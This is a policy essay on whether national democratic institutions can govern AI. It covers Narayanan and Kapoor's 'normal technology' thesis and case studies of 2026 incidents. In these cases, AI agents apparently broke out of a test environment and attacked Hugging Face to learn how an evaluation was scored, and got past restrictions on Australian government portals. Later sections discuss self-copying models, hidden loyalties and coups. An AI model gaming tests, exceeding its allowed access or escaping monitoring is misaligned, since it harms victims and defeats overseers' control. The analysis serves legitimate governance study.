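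Cruise lost its licence, fell behind Waymo and was due to close in 2025. Uber had to sell its unit. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that poor safety helped cause both failures, and that regulation played a small but helpful role. Four companies are too few to prove this, and Tesla, which faced lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny, had not clearly suffered for its approach when they wrote. But the case does show that light rules backed by a credible threat can stop a careless firm from winning.

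Three conditions made this possible. The harm was visible, because a car crash happens in public, has an identifiable victim and follows soon after the mistake that caused it. There was time to correct mistakes, because the technology took more than two decades to develop and a single crash injures only a few people. And the companies were subject to American courts, since nobody can run a taxi service in an American city from outside the country's jurisdiction.

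Social media lacked the first condition, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat it as a case that went differently. Any harm a recommendation algorithm does is spread over millions of users and is hard to trace to any one decision.

Democracies can also act before harm occurs. American law has required strict review of the safety and effectiveness of new medicines since 1962. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) recall the standard complaint that this makes patients wait for useful drugs. A regulator of AI models would face the same complaint, but the medicines law has lasted more than sixty years despite it.

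### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word doesn't mean unimportant. They claim that AI will change society at a speed institutions can handle, because a new method must first go through several slow stages. Somebody must turn it into a product, people and firms must adopt it, and organisations must then rearrange their work around it. Electric power didn't clearly raise productivity until nearly 40 years after the first central generating station, because factory owners first had to redesign their factories.

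In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is spreading slowly, as earlier technologies did. They had previously found that most of about 50 uses of prediction software in decisions about people, such as assessing the risk that somebody will commit a crime, relied on decades-old statistical methods. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

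They therefore favour resilience (a society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it) over non-proliferation (limits on who can obtain powerful AI). They argue that many organisations already know how to train capable models and that training keeps getting cheaper, so a government trying to limit access would need increasingly harsh controls. The controls would also leave a few companies supplying everyone. If most products depended on one model, a single flaw in it would expose them all, much as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. Screening orders for dangerous biological materials, by contrast, works whether or not an attacker had help from AI.

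This is a case against certain restrictions, and it leaves plenty of room for regulation. According to a review on the law site Jotwell, it doesn't extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. It also has a large gap, because Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, where rivalry between states is hardest for any national court to restrain.

They defended the policy again in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an answer to the journalist Derek Thompson's *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson agreed with them about the economy but thought AI's dangers might justify keeping some products off the market. They replied that an intervention becomes more "extraordinary", and needs a stronger justification, the more it restricts people because of harm that hasn't happened,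 burdens those who wouldn't cause it, and bypasses the normal process of making law. The US order that cut off access to two Anthropic models came three weeks later and arguably did all three.

They also cite past overreach by the US government, which restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive decisions later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

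### What 2026 has done to the argument

The economic premise has held up best. By May 2026 American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had looked vulnerable. These figures make a sudden transformation of the whole economy unlikely, though national averages can hide losses among particular groups.

The premise that risk comes mainly from deployment has held up worst. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought the speed of progress in AI methods mattered little, because both benefits and risks would arise when people put AI to use. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 an agent running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation. Nobody had deployed the agent in the ordinary sense. According to a commentary from the University of Sydney, the cause was a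 gross failure of security governance at OpenAI, and there was no sign of an emerging superintelligence. This fits with treating AI as a normal technology, since regulators deal with negligent companies all the time, but rules that apply only from the point of sale come too late to prevent such incidents.

Newer evidence also weakens a third premise, that agents are too unreliable for much real work. In 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan saw a persistent gap between what agents could do and what they could do reliably. In a May 2026 post in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, they and three colleagues examined Google's claim that its agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They found serious faults in the claim, but accepted that it added to mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods on certain tasks with little or no human help.

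Their argument about misuse never depended on slow adoption because, as the May essay says, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a company to reorganise its departments. So although workers and firms may have decades to adjust, hospitals and power grids may have only months, because Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that openly available models are no more than a few months behind the best ones. They use this short gap to show that restricting access gains little time, but it also means that defences have to be ready very soon.

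Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that the United States is badly placed to build resilience. Resilience requires Congress to pass laws and provide money, and many agencies to work together, in a system with too many points at which somebody can block a decision. They had seen no concrete federal action even on measures that both sides of the debate support, such as transparency rules and auditing. One can still argue that democratic institutions could manage AI, but it is harder to argue that they already do.

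Some critics reject the comparison with earlier technologies. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but says it doesn't follow that the technology is normal. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks AI can't be treated as normal if it advances as much as he expects. Both are right that a slow start proves little about the later course, but it does provide experience with weaker systems before stronger ones arrive.

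Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Testing this prediction could help settle the matter. The persuasion claim covers only acts against people's own interests, so an AI system that raised more for charity than professional fundraisers would not refute it, because people often give to charity willingly.

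### Whether many regulators learn faster than one

Supporters of the present system also see an advantage in having many institutions with overlapping powers, an arrangement political scientists call polycentric. Different authorities can try different rules at the same time, compare the results and copy what works, and one authority's mistake doesn't bind the others. An essay collected by the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) calls this variety a form of resilience, since no single model of governance can then fail everywhere. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and would like regulators to compete with each other.

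Overlap between regulators helps if any one of them can block a model, but it does harm if the developer needs approval from only one and can choose the most lenient. Suppose five regulators each have an independent 70% chance of noticing a dangerous flaw in a model. If any one of them can block it, the chance that it gets through is only about 0.2% (0.3^5). If the developer can choose which one to ask, the model gets through unless all five notice the flaw, and the chance of that is about 83% (1 − 0.7^5).

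The first arrangement is common within a country, where a product may have to satisfy a safety agency, a competition authority and the courts. But a developer can often move to another country. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that companies already warn governments that compliance costs will drive development to less restrictive places. Trial and error also requires that people can survive the errors, so it suits hiring software much better than pandemic viruses.

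### Four tests

The most common objection is that governments act too slowly. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research finding that AI rules concentrate on deployment and later stages, after developers have made the important design choices. Defenders answer that most people encounter AI once it is deployed, and that governments can correct problems then. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading is thought to have played a part, regulators introduced circuit breakers that halt trading. Defenders also argue that slow lawmaking prevents mistakes. In 1995 a US senator proposed making it a crime to publish bomb-making information on the internet, but by the time Congress passed the measure, it covered only people who knowingly helped a criminal.

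This is a good answer for AI in banks and hospitals, but a poor one for accidents during training or testing. National legislatures can also regulate training and testing, however, so if their laws come too late, that is mainly a reason to regulate earlier.

Regulators may also come to serve the companies they oversee, which is known as capture. This is a particular danger in AI because the companies hold most of the expertise. The defenders reply that capturing a dozen agencies, several courts and the press is much harder than capturing one body, and that a single world regulator would be the most valuable target. This is probably their strongest reply, but it depends on the agencies having independent sources of information. If all twelve rely on the same company's test results, they can all make the same mistake.

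Capture can also be hard to distinguish from ordinary politics. When US Vice President JD Vance said in Paris in 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", he was stating the policy of an elected government. Voters can reverse such a policy, but an irreversible mistake might happen first.

The press and the courts can only respond to what they know, and AI companies keep a good deal secret, so harm from AI can be harder to see than a car crash. Google did not publish the prompt, the code or the agents' logs for the operating system, so outsiders could not check its claim. According to *AI #185*, a weekly review of AI news, OpenAI chose not to disclose an incident that came before the attack on Hugging Face.

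Narayanan and Kapoor support several remedies: compulsory incident reporting, transparency requirements, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers. Democracies have imposed similar duties on other industries. The earlier incident came to light only after the larger attack. Defenders can argue that openness still worked eventually, but an early report might have helped others prepare for that attack.

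Foreigners have the weakest protection because a democratic government answers to its own voters, who may accept a risk that falls mostly on people elsewhere. The essay from the Imagining the Digital Future Center predicts that algorithms will harm many people who never use AI, and argues that those affected must have a voice.

The defenders have two replies. The first is that domestic safety rules often benefit foreigners, because a model that is safe for Americans is usually safe for Barbadians too. The second is that a world body would give a voice to governments, many of which don't represent their own people either. The first reply is convincing where a danger threatens everyone alike, since Americans and Barbadians want roughly the same precautions against a pandemic or an uncontrolled AI. But their interests diverge over a cyberattack on a foreign bank, or an order that cuts off foreign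 users. In such cases, the checks inside the United States could work perfectly and still leave foreigners unprotected. The second reply is a fair criticism of world bodies, but it doesn't help the bank's owner. A compensation treaty or access to American courts would help, without any general transfer of authority.

### Adequate today, or adequate for superintelligence

The argument is reasonably strong for the AI that companies sell and governments use today. Most of the harm falls within reach of some national law, and the main failures are that legislatures haven't passed the laws or funded the agencies needed. A world authority could not easily make up for either.

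Both sides largely agree that superintelligence is a different problem. Narayanan and Kapoor consider the usual concept incoherent and decline to predict what will follow the period they describe. But they accept that defending against such a system would require "concentrating power and exercising central control over AI technology". A national government, rather than a global body, could exercise that control. Bullock and colleagues, who are more confident that AGI will arrive, warn that existing institutions, including representative democracy, may be inadequate to deal with superintelligence.

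Advanced AI may lack the conditions that helped with self-driving cars. If a system behaved well in testing and badly afterwards, people would discover the harm late. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem, though they acknowledge that researchers have already observed some of it in leading models. An intelligence explosion would leave little time to correct mistakes. A court can't summon a model that has copied itself abroad, or a foreign government that runs its own project.

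Narayanan and Kapoor therefore advise governments to begin with measures that help in either future, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. They also advise governments to promote competition and open models cautiously, and to be ready to change course if AI develops differently from what they expect. Changing course may do little about open models already released, since nobody can recall them.

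## How democratic institutions handled the AI incidents of 2026

Defenders of national democracy expect harm to lead to scrutiny, and scrutiny to lead to better rules. Two break-ins by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, one at an Australian government website and the other at Hugging Face, tested that expectation. Four questions help to judge how well institutions coped: who discovered the harm, how long it took, whether anyone could compel the company to answer, and whether the remedy applied across borders.

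### The Medicare breach

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending, using an internal model without the usual safeguards of the company's public products. After failing to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, it turned to a portal where researchers look up aggregate statistics from Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme. The agent got past the portal's restrictions and opened non-public files, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* recounts from documents that a minister later gave to parliament. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

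| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent opens non-public files | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells the intelligence service responsible for cybersecurity and takes the portal offline | 89 |
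| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |
| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions at a parliamentary hearing | 110 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review | 145 |

Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack in July prompted the company to search billions of past agent runs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

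For the first 55 of the 84 days before that email, OpenAI apparently did not know what its agent had done. It then knew for 29 days without telling the victim. Kwon said staff had wanted to establish more of the facts first. He said in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* that they had also treated the breach as a technical matter for technical staff, which is why the email went to a generic inbox and not to a minister.

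The Australian government then added to the delay. Services Australia's security staff saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived, during a daily check of an inbox that receives tips from the public. They rated the incident "low" in impact, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September described it as having no regulatory implications. Less than eight weeks later, the government announced that it would create an AI regulator because of the incident.

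Officials also hoped to control the publicity. The agency's head of information security wrote that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI would publish nothing without mutual consent. This became public because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents, and the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages on 23 November. It has not released the full review, and Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese suggested national security was the reason. The senator's request exposed the government's failings as well as the company's, and a world body might lack this kind of check.

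The first public account was also too reassuring. In September, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the agent's contacts with three other government websites appeared to be "entirely normal", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

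### What Australia could compel

Australia had little power to make OpenAI answer. A Senate committee with a separate inquiry into AI invited Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to a hearing on 1 October, but neither went. Both companies said the invitation had come too late. The committee could not have forced them to attend because it cannot summon executives outside the country, according to a Russian report, *Альтман и Амодей пропустят слушания в Сенате Австралии по ИИ* (2026).

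Kwon flew in voluntarily for the hearing on 6 October and began with an apology. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) treats his seniority as a sign that OpenAI was serious about repairing relations, but notes that Altman would have attracted far more attention. The committee got useful answers, though from a witness OpenAI had chosen.

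Criminal law offered little more. Albanese said in September that an inquiry would examine whether prosecutors could charge OpenAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). Australia's offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires intention or knowledge. In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an agent can have neither because it has no legal personality. A prosecutor would have to attribute intention or knowledge to the company, which is very difficult if nobody directed or foresaw what the agent did. American lawyers face a similar problem with the other break-ins of 2026, and The Next Web's *AI agents are breaking into companies on their own* concludes that nobody can yet say who is liable.

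Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, still wanted a prosecution, arguing that OpenAI could easily have prevented the hack, for example by disconnecting the agent's computer from the internet. That is a good argument that the company was careless, but carelessness is not enough for an offence that requires intention or knowledge.

No court has had to decide the question. The Australian Federal Police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The victim was a government agency, so the government could have made that report itself. The case is therefore stronger evidence that the government was unwilling to test existing law than that the law has a gap.

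OpenAI also had no clear legal duty to send the email. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that notifying victims was at their discretion and said they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

Australia did have commercial and political influence. It had refused to exempt either company's model training from copyright law, and it was a possible site for new investment. A company that wanted better terms had good reason to apologise in person. A state with a much smaller market, such as Barbados, might not get the same treatment.

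### What Australia plans to change

The planned regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that break safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report incidents quickly. The AI Safety Institute, part of the industry department, would carry out the checks. Albanese listed mandatory reporting among the measures his government had accepted, although the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), asked the government only to "consider" it. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and none of these measures is likely to have consequences for the June breach.

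The review also suggested a new offence of failing to prevent harm. A company would commit it if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that. This would largely solve Hattie's problem, because a prosecutor could point to poor precautions without proving that anyone intended the break-in.

A reporting duty would shorten only part of the delay. If OpenAI had been obliged to notify Australia within three days of learning about the breach, its email would have arrived 58 days after the event instead of 84. OpenAI would still have taken 55 days to notice the breach. To shorten that period, the company would have to watch its agents more closely or the government would have to watch its own websites. A strict duty could also discourage companies from searching old records for problems, which may be why the plan is expected to give those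 that report promptly some protection from penalties.

The government will also need people who can question what a company tells it. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the plan provided for such people. Australia can make a foreign company pay a fine only if the company has assets, staff or customers in Australia that it doesn't want to lose. OpenAI has all three, but a developer that did no business in Australia could ignore the fine.

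### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents had probably done it until 20 July, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The company publicly admitted this the next day (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*).

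Outside researchers then examined the case. On 26 August the AI safety organisation Redwood released a report, and METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

These researchers added to the company's account. According to PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, the agents had been set a test and concluded that Hugging Face would have the solution. METR thought they attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better would not stop an agent looking for the scoring method. But METR and Redwood are private organisations with no right to demand a company's records, so they need the company's consent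 for an investigation like this.

A third incident shows how much OpenAI's conduct changed. Around the end of September, its agents broke into a New South Wales government system, and OpenAI told the state within 48 hours. Kwon said the company was by then monitoring models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unauthorised contact with the internet.

| Question | Medicare, June | Hugging Face, July | New South Wales, about September |
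|---|---|---|---|
| Who discovered it? | OpenAI, in a later search | The victim | OpenAI, through live monitoring |
| How long did it take? | 84 days until the victim knew | 3 to 5 days until the victim disclosed it, 7 to 9 until OpenAI recognised its agents | The victim knew within 48 hours |
| Could anyone compel an answer? | Not from executives abroad | Yes, American courts and agencies | Not from executives abroad |
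| Did the remedy cross borders? | Only through voluntary notice and an apology | It did not need to, since both companies are American | Only through voluntary notice |

The fall in reporting time from 84 days to two in a few months is the best evidence that existing institutions can correct a company's behaviour. No new law required the change. Bad publicity, angry governments and the prospect of regulation seem to have been enough, although one fast report does not prove that the next will be as fast.

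The comparison also shows how much detection depends on the victim. Hugging Face is a technology company that depends on its computer systems, while the Medicare portal was an outdated system, and the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected site only after the breach. If Hugging Face had been equally inattentive, OpenAI might not have searched its records, and Australia might still not know about the breach. Hugging Face's alertness led to the discovery of many other cases, and by October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide.

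Those notices depended on a search that no government could have made. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to search its records. Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems, said it had checked hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government sites. Both companies may well be right, but Australian officials had to rely on the companies' own accounts.

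Britain has gone further towards gathering its own information. Its AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models with the companies' cooperation, documented OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during cyber tests. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* notes that OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra days after the institute published its findings. OpenAI attributed the decision to its own tests, so the institute's influence is uncertain. Still, the institute found faults in leading models without waiting for a victim to complain.

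### What American and European law could reach

American authorities could compel OpenAI to answer because it is an American company. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can demand documents and testimony. *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (Reuters, 2026) reported that the agency was investigating the whole industry. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) says the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it can't have been a response to that disclosure. Senator Josh Hawley gave a more direct response in September, when he opened an inquiry into the attack.

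The White House preferred to rely on companies' promises. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses that term for AI in general. They agreed to have internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and legally unenforceable, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Auditors might have noticed earlier that OpenAI's test environments were insecure, but the accord would not have required them to tell Australia.

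American states have gone further than the federal government in requiring incident reports. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives them 72 hours.

These deadlines would probably have done little to help Australia. Several of California's incident categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the Medicare breach involved none of these. The reports also go to state officials, who don't have to warn a victim in another country. A duty to notify victims directly, in any country, would be a small change to such a law and would have addressed this problem better than most of what the United States did in 2026.

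The European Union has the strongest powers over foreign developers. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. It can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules apply to American companies that sell their models in Europe.

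Both break-ins happened before that date, and the Act might not have covered them even afterwards. It largely exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Lawyers could dispute whether the exemption still applies once an agent in testing reaches other people's computers. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that the attack exposed a "huge blind spot" in AI policy. The European exemption is an example, since it leaves unclear whether the Act covers the stage at which both incidents occurred.

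### Harms that allow no second attempt

The events of 2026 give defenders of national democracy a fair amount of support, because the response to the break-ins did not require a world authority. Disclosure, public questioning and proposals for new laws all followed, and OpenAI began to report incidents much faster.

But every improvement came after the harm, and institutions had time to make it because the harm was small. Albanese called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor and warned that incidents in other areas might be more serious. If an agent had released a dangerous virus in June, and disclosure had taken as long as it did in the Medicare case, the public would not have learned where the virus came from for 98 days.

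People would have noticed a serious harm sooner. Hospitals full of patients would attract more attention than a few opened files, and no official would record them as "low" impact. But noticing a harm is only useful if something can still be done about it. Victims can recover from a stolen file or a crashed website, and the legislature can learn from it, but this may not be possible after a pandemic or once a model has copied itself beyond anyone's control.

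The known incidents also make detection look better than it is, because they include only the breaches that somebody found. The Medicare breach very nearly went undetected. A more capable agent might leave fewer traces, and breaches could then go unnoticed for longer even as companies become quicker to report the ones they find.

Preventing harms of this kind depends on the power to inspect a company before anything goes wrong. An international duty to report incidents would have produced the Medicare email no sooner than an Australian duty with the same deadline, but an inspector with access to OpenAI's test environments might have prevented the breach. The United States could appoint such an inspector by passing a law, without a treaty, and its order to Anthropic in June shows that it will intervene in a laboratory's business when it chooses to. Australia can demand access as a condition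 of doing business there, as its planned regulator would, but a company could leave the Australian market instead, and its agents would still be able to reach Australian websites.

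## How to divide power between AI companies and their government

The United States doesn't need a treaty to inspect its AI companies or to stop a dangerous model. But a government with that power could also use it to punish critics, or to take the most capable models for itself. A company strong enough to resist an abusive government might also be able to ignore a justified safety order. Anyone comparing ways to divide power within a country therefore has to ask who could stop a dangerous release and who could stop an abusive government.

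### From private company to national project

The main options form a scale, from least to most government control.

| Arrangement | Who can stop a dangerous release | Who can stop an abusive government |
|---|---|---|
| Private company under ordinary law | The company; courts and officials, mostly after harm | Courts and voters; the company, by refusing to help |
| Licensed company | The company or the regulator | The same, but officials can threaten the company's licence |
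| Close public-private partnership | The company or the officials working inside it | Courts and voters; managers, if they can afford to lose the government's support |
| Nationalised project | The government alone | Courts, legislators and the project's own staff, if they know what is happening |

Under ordinary law, a company decides when its model is ready and whether to work for the government. Its refusal limits officials only if they can't buy an equally good model from a competitor.

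Under a licensing system, a company needs a regulator's approval before it trains or releases certain models. But the power to withdraw a licence for safety reasons also lets officials threaten companies for political reasons. Courts can restrain officials if the law requires the regulator to give reasons for its decisions.

In a close partnership, officials take part in the company's decisions. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that the US government has great influence over defence contractors such as Lockheed Martin, although it typically owns no stake in them. It is their main buyer, decides who receives security clearance, places staff in their facilities and can force them to give its orders priority. Officials this close to an AI company would hear about a dangerous model early, but managers who depended on the government for most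 of their business would find it hard to refuse an abusive request.

If a government nationalises AI development, it can stop any release, but it can also go ahead when it shouldn't. Courts, legislators and staff could still object, though secrecy weakens all of them. Bostrom notes that only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. Harry Truman, the vice president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

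### Open global investment

Bostrom proposes open global investment, in which one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments all over the world can buy their shares, and the host government sets safety rules and promises not to seize the companies. He thinks the present situation already resembles this, so the proposal is partly an argument against nationalisation.

Bostrom's fullest example is an imaginary American company, AGI Corp. Private investors, foreign governments and state investment funds would buy shares, perhaps with a limit of 20% for any one country. Ideally, charities that aim to benefit all of humanity would hold a significant portion. The company's board would meet more often than most and have extra resources for internal oversight. The US government could block unsafe products, vet technical staff, or halt the development of more advanced models until the company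 met safety standards. It might also help AGI Corp absorb its competitors. In another version, several companies would compete, and Bostrom doesn't say which is better.

Investors would need some assurance that the government would not take the company once it became very valuable. Bostrom suggests public pledges, laws and treaties against nationalisation or punitive taxes, and having foreign holding companies own some of the intellectual property. AGI Corp could also place data centres in several countries so that no single government could seize everything. He also considers giving foreign governments shared keys that could shut down American data centres if the US government broke its promises.

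He gives three reasons for preferring this model. Property law and corporate law are old and well tested, so they may be more dependable than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership gives powerful people at home and abroad a personal interest in protecting the company, and gives rival countries an alternative to racing or sabotage. The plan also has a realistic chance of happening soon, because it requires less of the people who now hold power than a world project would.

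The model would also create what Bostrom calls a "dual veto", in which the company and the government each have significant power, since the government could forbid a product and the company could decline to make one. He expects this to reduce the risk of extreme concentrations of power, particularly because a company operates in civil society and is more transparent than a project run by security agencies.

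Protecting one veto can weaken the other. A data centre abroad makes it harder for an American president to seize the company, but also harder for an American regulator to shut down a dangerous model. The regulator could still order the company's managers to shut it down, and they would normally obey. If they didn't, the regulator would need help from the host country's government.

Speed causes a further problem. Bostrom compares an intelligence explosion to a military campaign, which nobody can run by issuing regulations. He therefore thinks effective oversight might require government representatives inside the company, an oversight board or a formal partnership. These arrangements would let the government veto decisions faster but weaken the company's veto, at the time when both vetoes mattered most. Bostrom recognises that shareholders would then need extra protection, but a promise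 to respect their property would not preserve managers' freedom to refuse an order.

### Who would own the shares

Bostrom also argues that open investment would be fairer than an American national project. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything.

The United States has about 4.2% of the world's people. If they all had equal stakes in a national project and everyone else had none, the Gini coefficient of those stakes would be about 0.96. The coefficient is based on a curve that ranks the world's population from smallest stake to largest and shows the share of the total that each fraction of people, counting from the bottom, holds. Here the curve stays at zero for the first 95.8% of people, then rises in a straight line to 100%. The triangle under it has area B = ½ × 0.042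 = 0.021, and the Gini coefficient is 1 − 2B.

For comparison, the coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89. No standard database gives a figure for shares, but Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92, because share ownership is more concentrated than wealth. In the United States, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares and about 35% of all wealth. By this measure, open investment is slightly more equal than an American project, even if we generously assume that the project would benefit all Americans equally. Taxes on the company's profits and competition between several companies could spread the gains further.

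The difference is small and depends heavily on using the United States as the comparison. China has about 17% of the world's people, so a Chinese national project would score about 0.83 on the same assumptions, which is better than open investment, but few people would conclude from this that the Chinese state should build AGI. A project owned by several countries would also score better than open investment if their citizens had equal stakes and made up more than about a tenth of humanity.

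Bostrom applies the figures to influence as well as money, but share ownership is a poor measure of voting power. He suggests, only as an illustration, that ordinary shares could carry one vote each and special founder shares 1,000. If a company had 999 ordinary shares and one special share, the special share's owner could outvote everyone else combined. Bostrom would also like voting rights to be widely distributed, but the Gini calculation doesn't require it.

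Even with one vote per share, most people would have almost no influence, because the richest 1% own nearly half of the world's wealth. Many small investors also leave voting to their fund managers. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, control about 25% of the votes in the large American companies that make up the S&P 500 index. Bostrom compares them to elected representatives, but the comparison is weak because rich and poor voters have an equal say in an election.

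He accepts that people in poorer countries would have very little influence, but replies that they might have even less over an American national project or a privately held company. That is probably true, and it makes open investment a reasonable way to share profits more widely, but it gives little reason to let shareholders decide questions of war, policing or constitutional rights.

### If the first AGI project came to rule

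These political questions would matter most if one project gained power over everyone else. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes how this could happen. The project that first builds AGI must decide whom the AGI obeys, and its governing board would probably keep the final say. If a large intelligence explosion followed, the project could gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone stopped it. It might then become a world government in practice, although nobody had chosen it.

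Forethought argues that this possibility makes a government-led project more desirable. Nobody has designed or tested corporate governance to control political power. A chief executive with AGI might outwit the board, make a private deal with it or ignore it. Even if the board kept control, the largest shareholders would hold power. Democratic government has many faults, but people have used it to restrain rulers. Forethought would prefer several democracies to share control, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian.

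The note also predicts that the government will intervene in a private project anyway. If the government waits until a company is close to AGI, it might take over hastily, with no plan for sharing control.

Forethought holds these views weakly, and says only that the risk of accidental world government makes public leadership more desirable than it would otherwise be. It also concedes a point that supports Bostrom's position: a private company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force, while a government's project has no such authority above it.

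Nationalisation could therefore make an AI project more likely to come to rule, but less likely to become a dictatorship if it did. Suppose a private project had a 5% chance of coming to rule, and an 80% chance of becoming a dictatorship if it did. Its total risk of dictatorship would be 4%. If a government project had a 20% chance of coming to rule and a 30% chance of then becoming a dictatorship, its risk would be 6%. If its chance of ruling were only 10%, its risk would be 3%, lower than the private project's. Nobody knows the real numbers, so the note doesn't settle whether a state should nationalise AI projects. But it does show that a company's ordinary board is not an adequate safeguard if the company could come to rule.

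### When leaders no longer need people

A leader who wants to seize power illegally normally needs many people to help. Soldiers and officials must carry out orders, and technicians must keep communications running. Any of them can refuse, delay or warn the public. If a plan needs 200 people and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is about 87%. If AI replaces most of these people and the plan needs only five, the chance falls to about 5%.

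Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a very small group, or even one person, to take over an established democracy:

- Political or military leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them.
- The head of an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that other people then use. Military robots might pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
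- A few people in a company or government could keep the best AI for themselves, and use its abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking to gain power.

The danger can therefore come from a company as well as a state. Nationalising AI companies would remove their chief executives from power but give the same opportunities to the officials who took over.

Davidson and colleagues propose that developers set and enforce rules against such misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share the most capable systems among several independent groups. They also propose that governments adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier. If two companies supplied the AI systems an army depended on, a secret loyalty in one company's models would not give its chief executive control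 of all of them.

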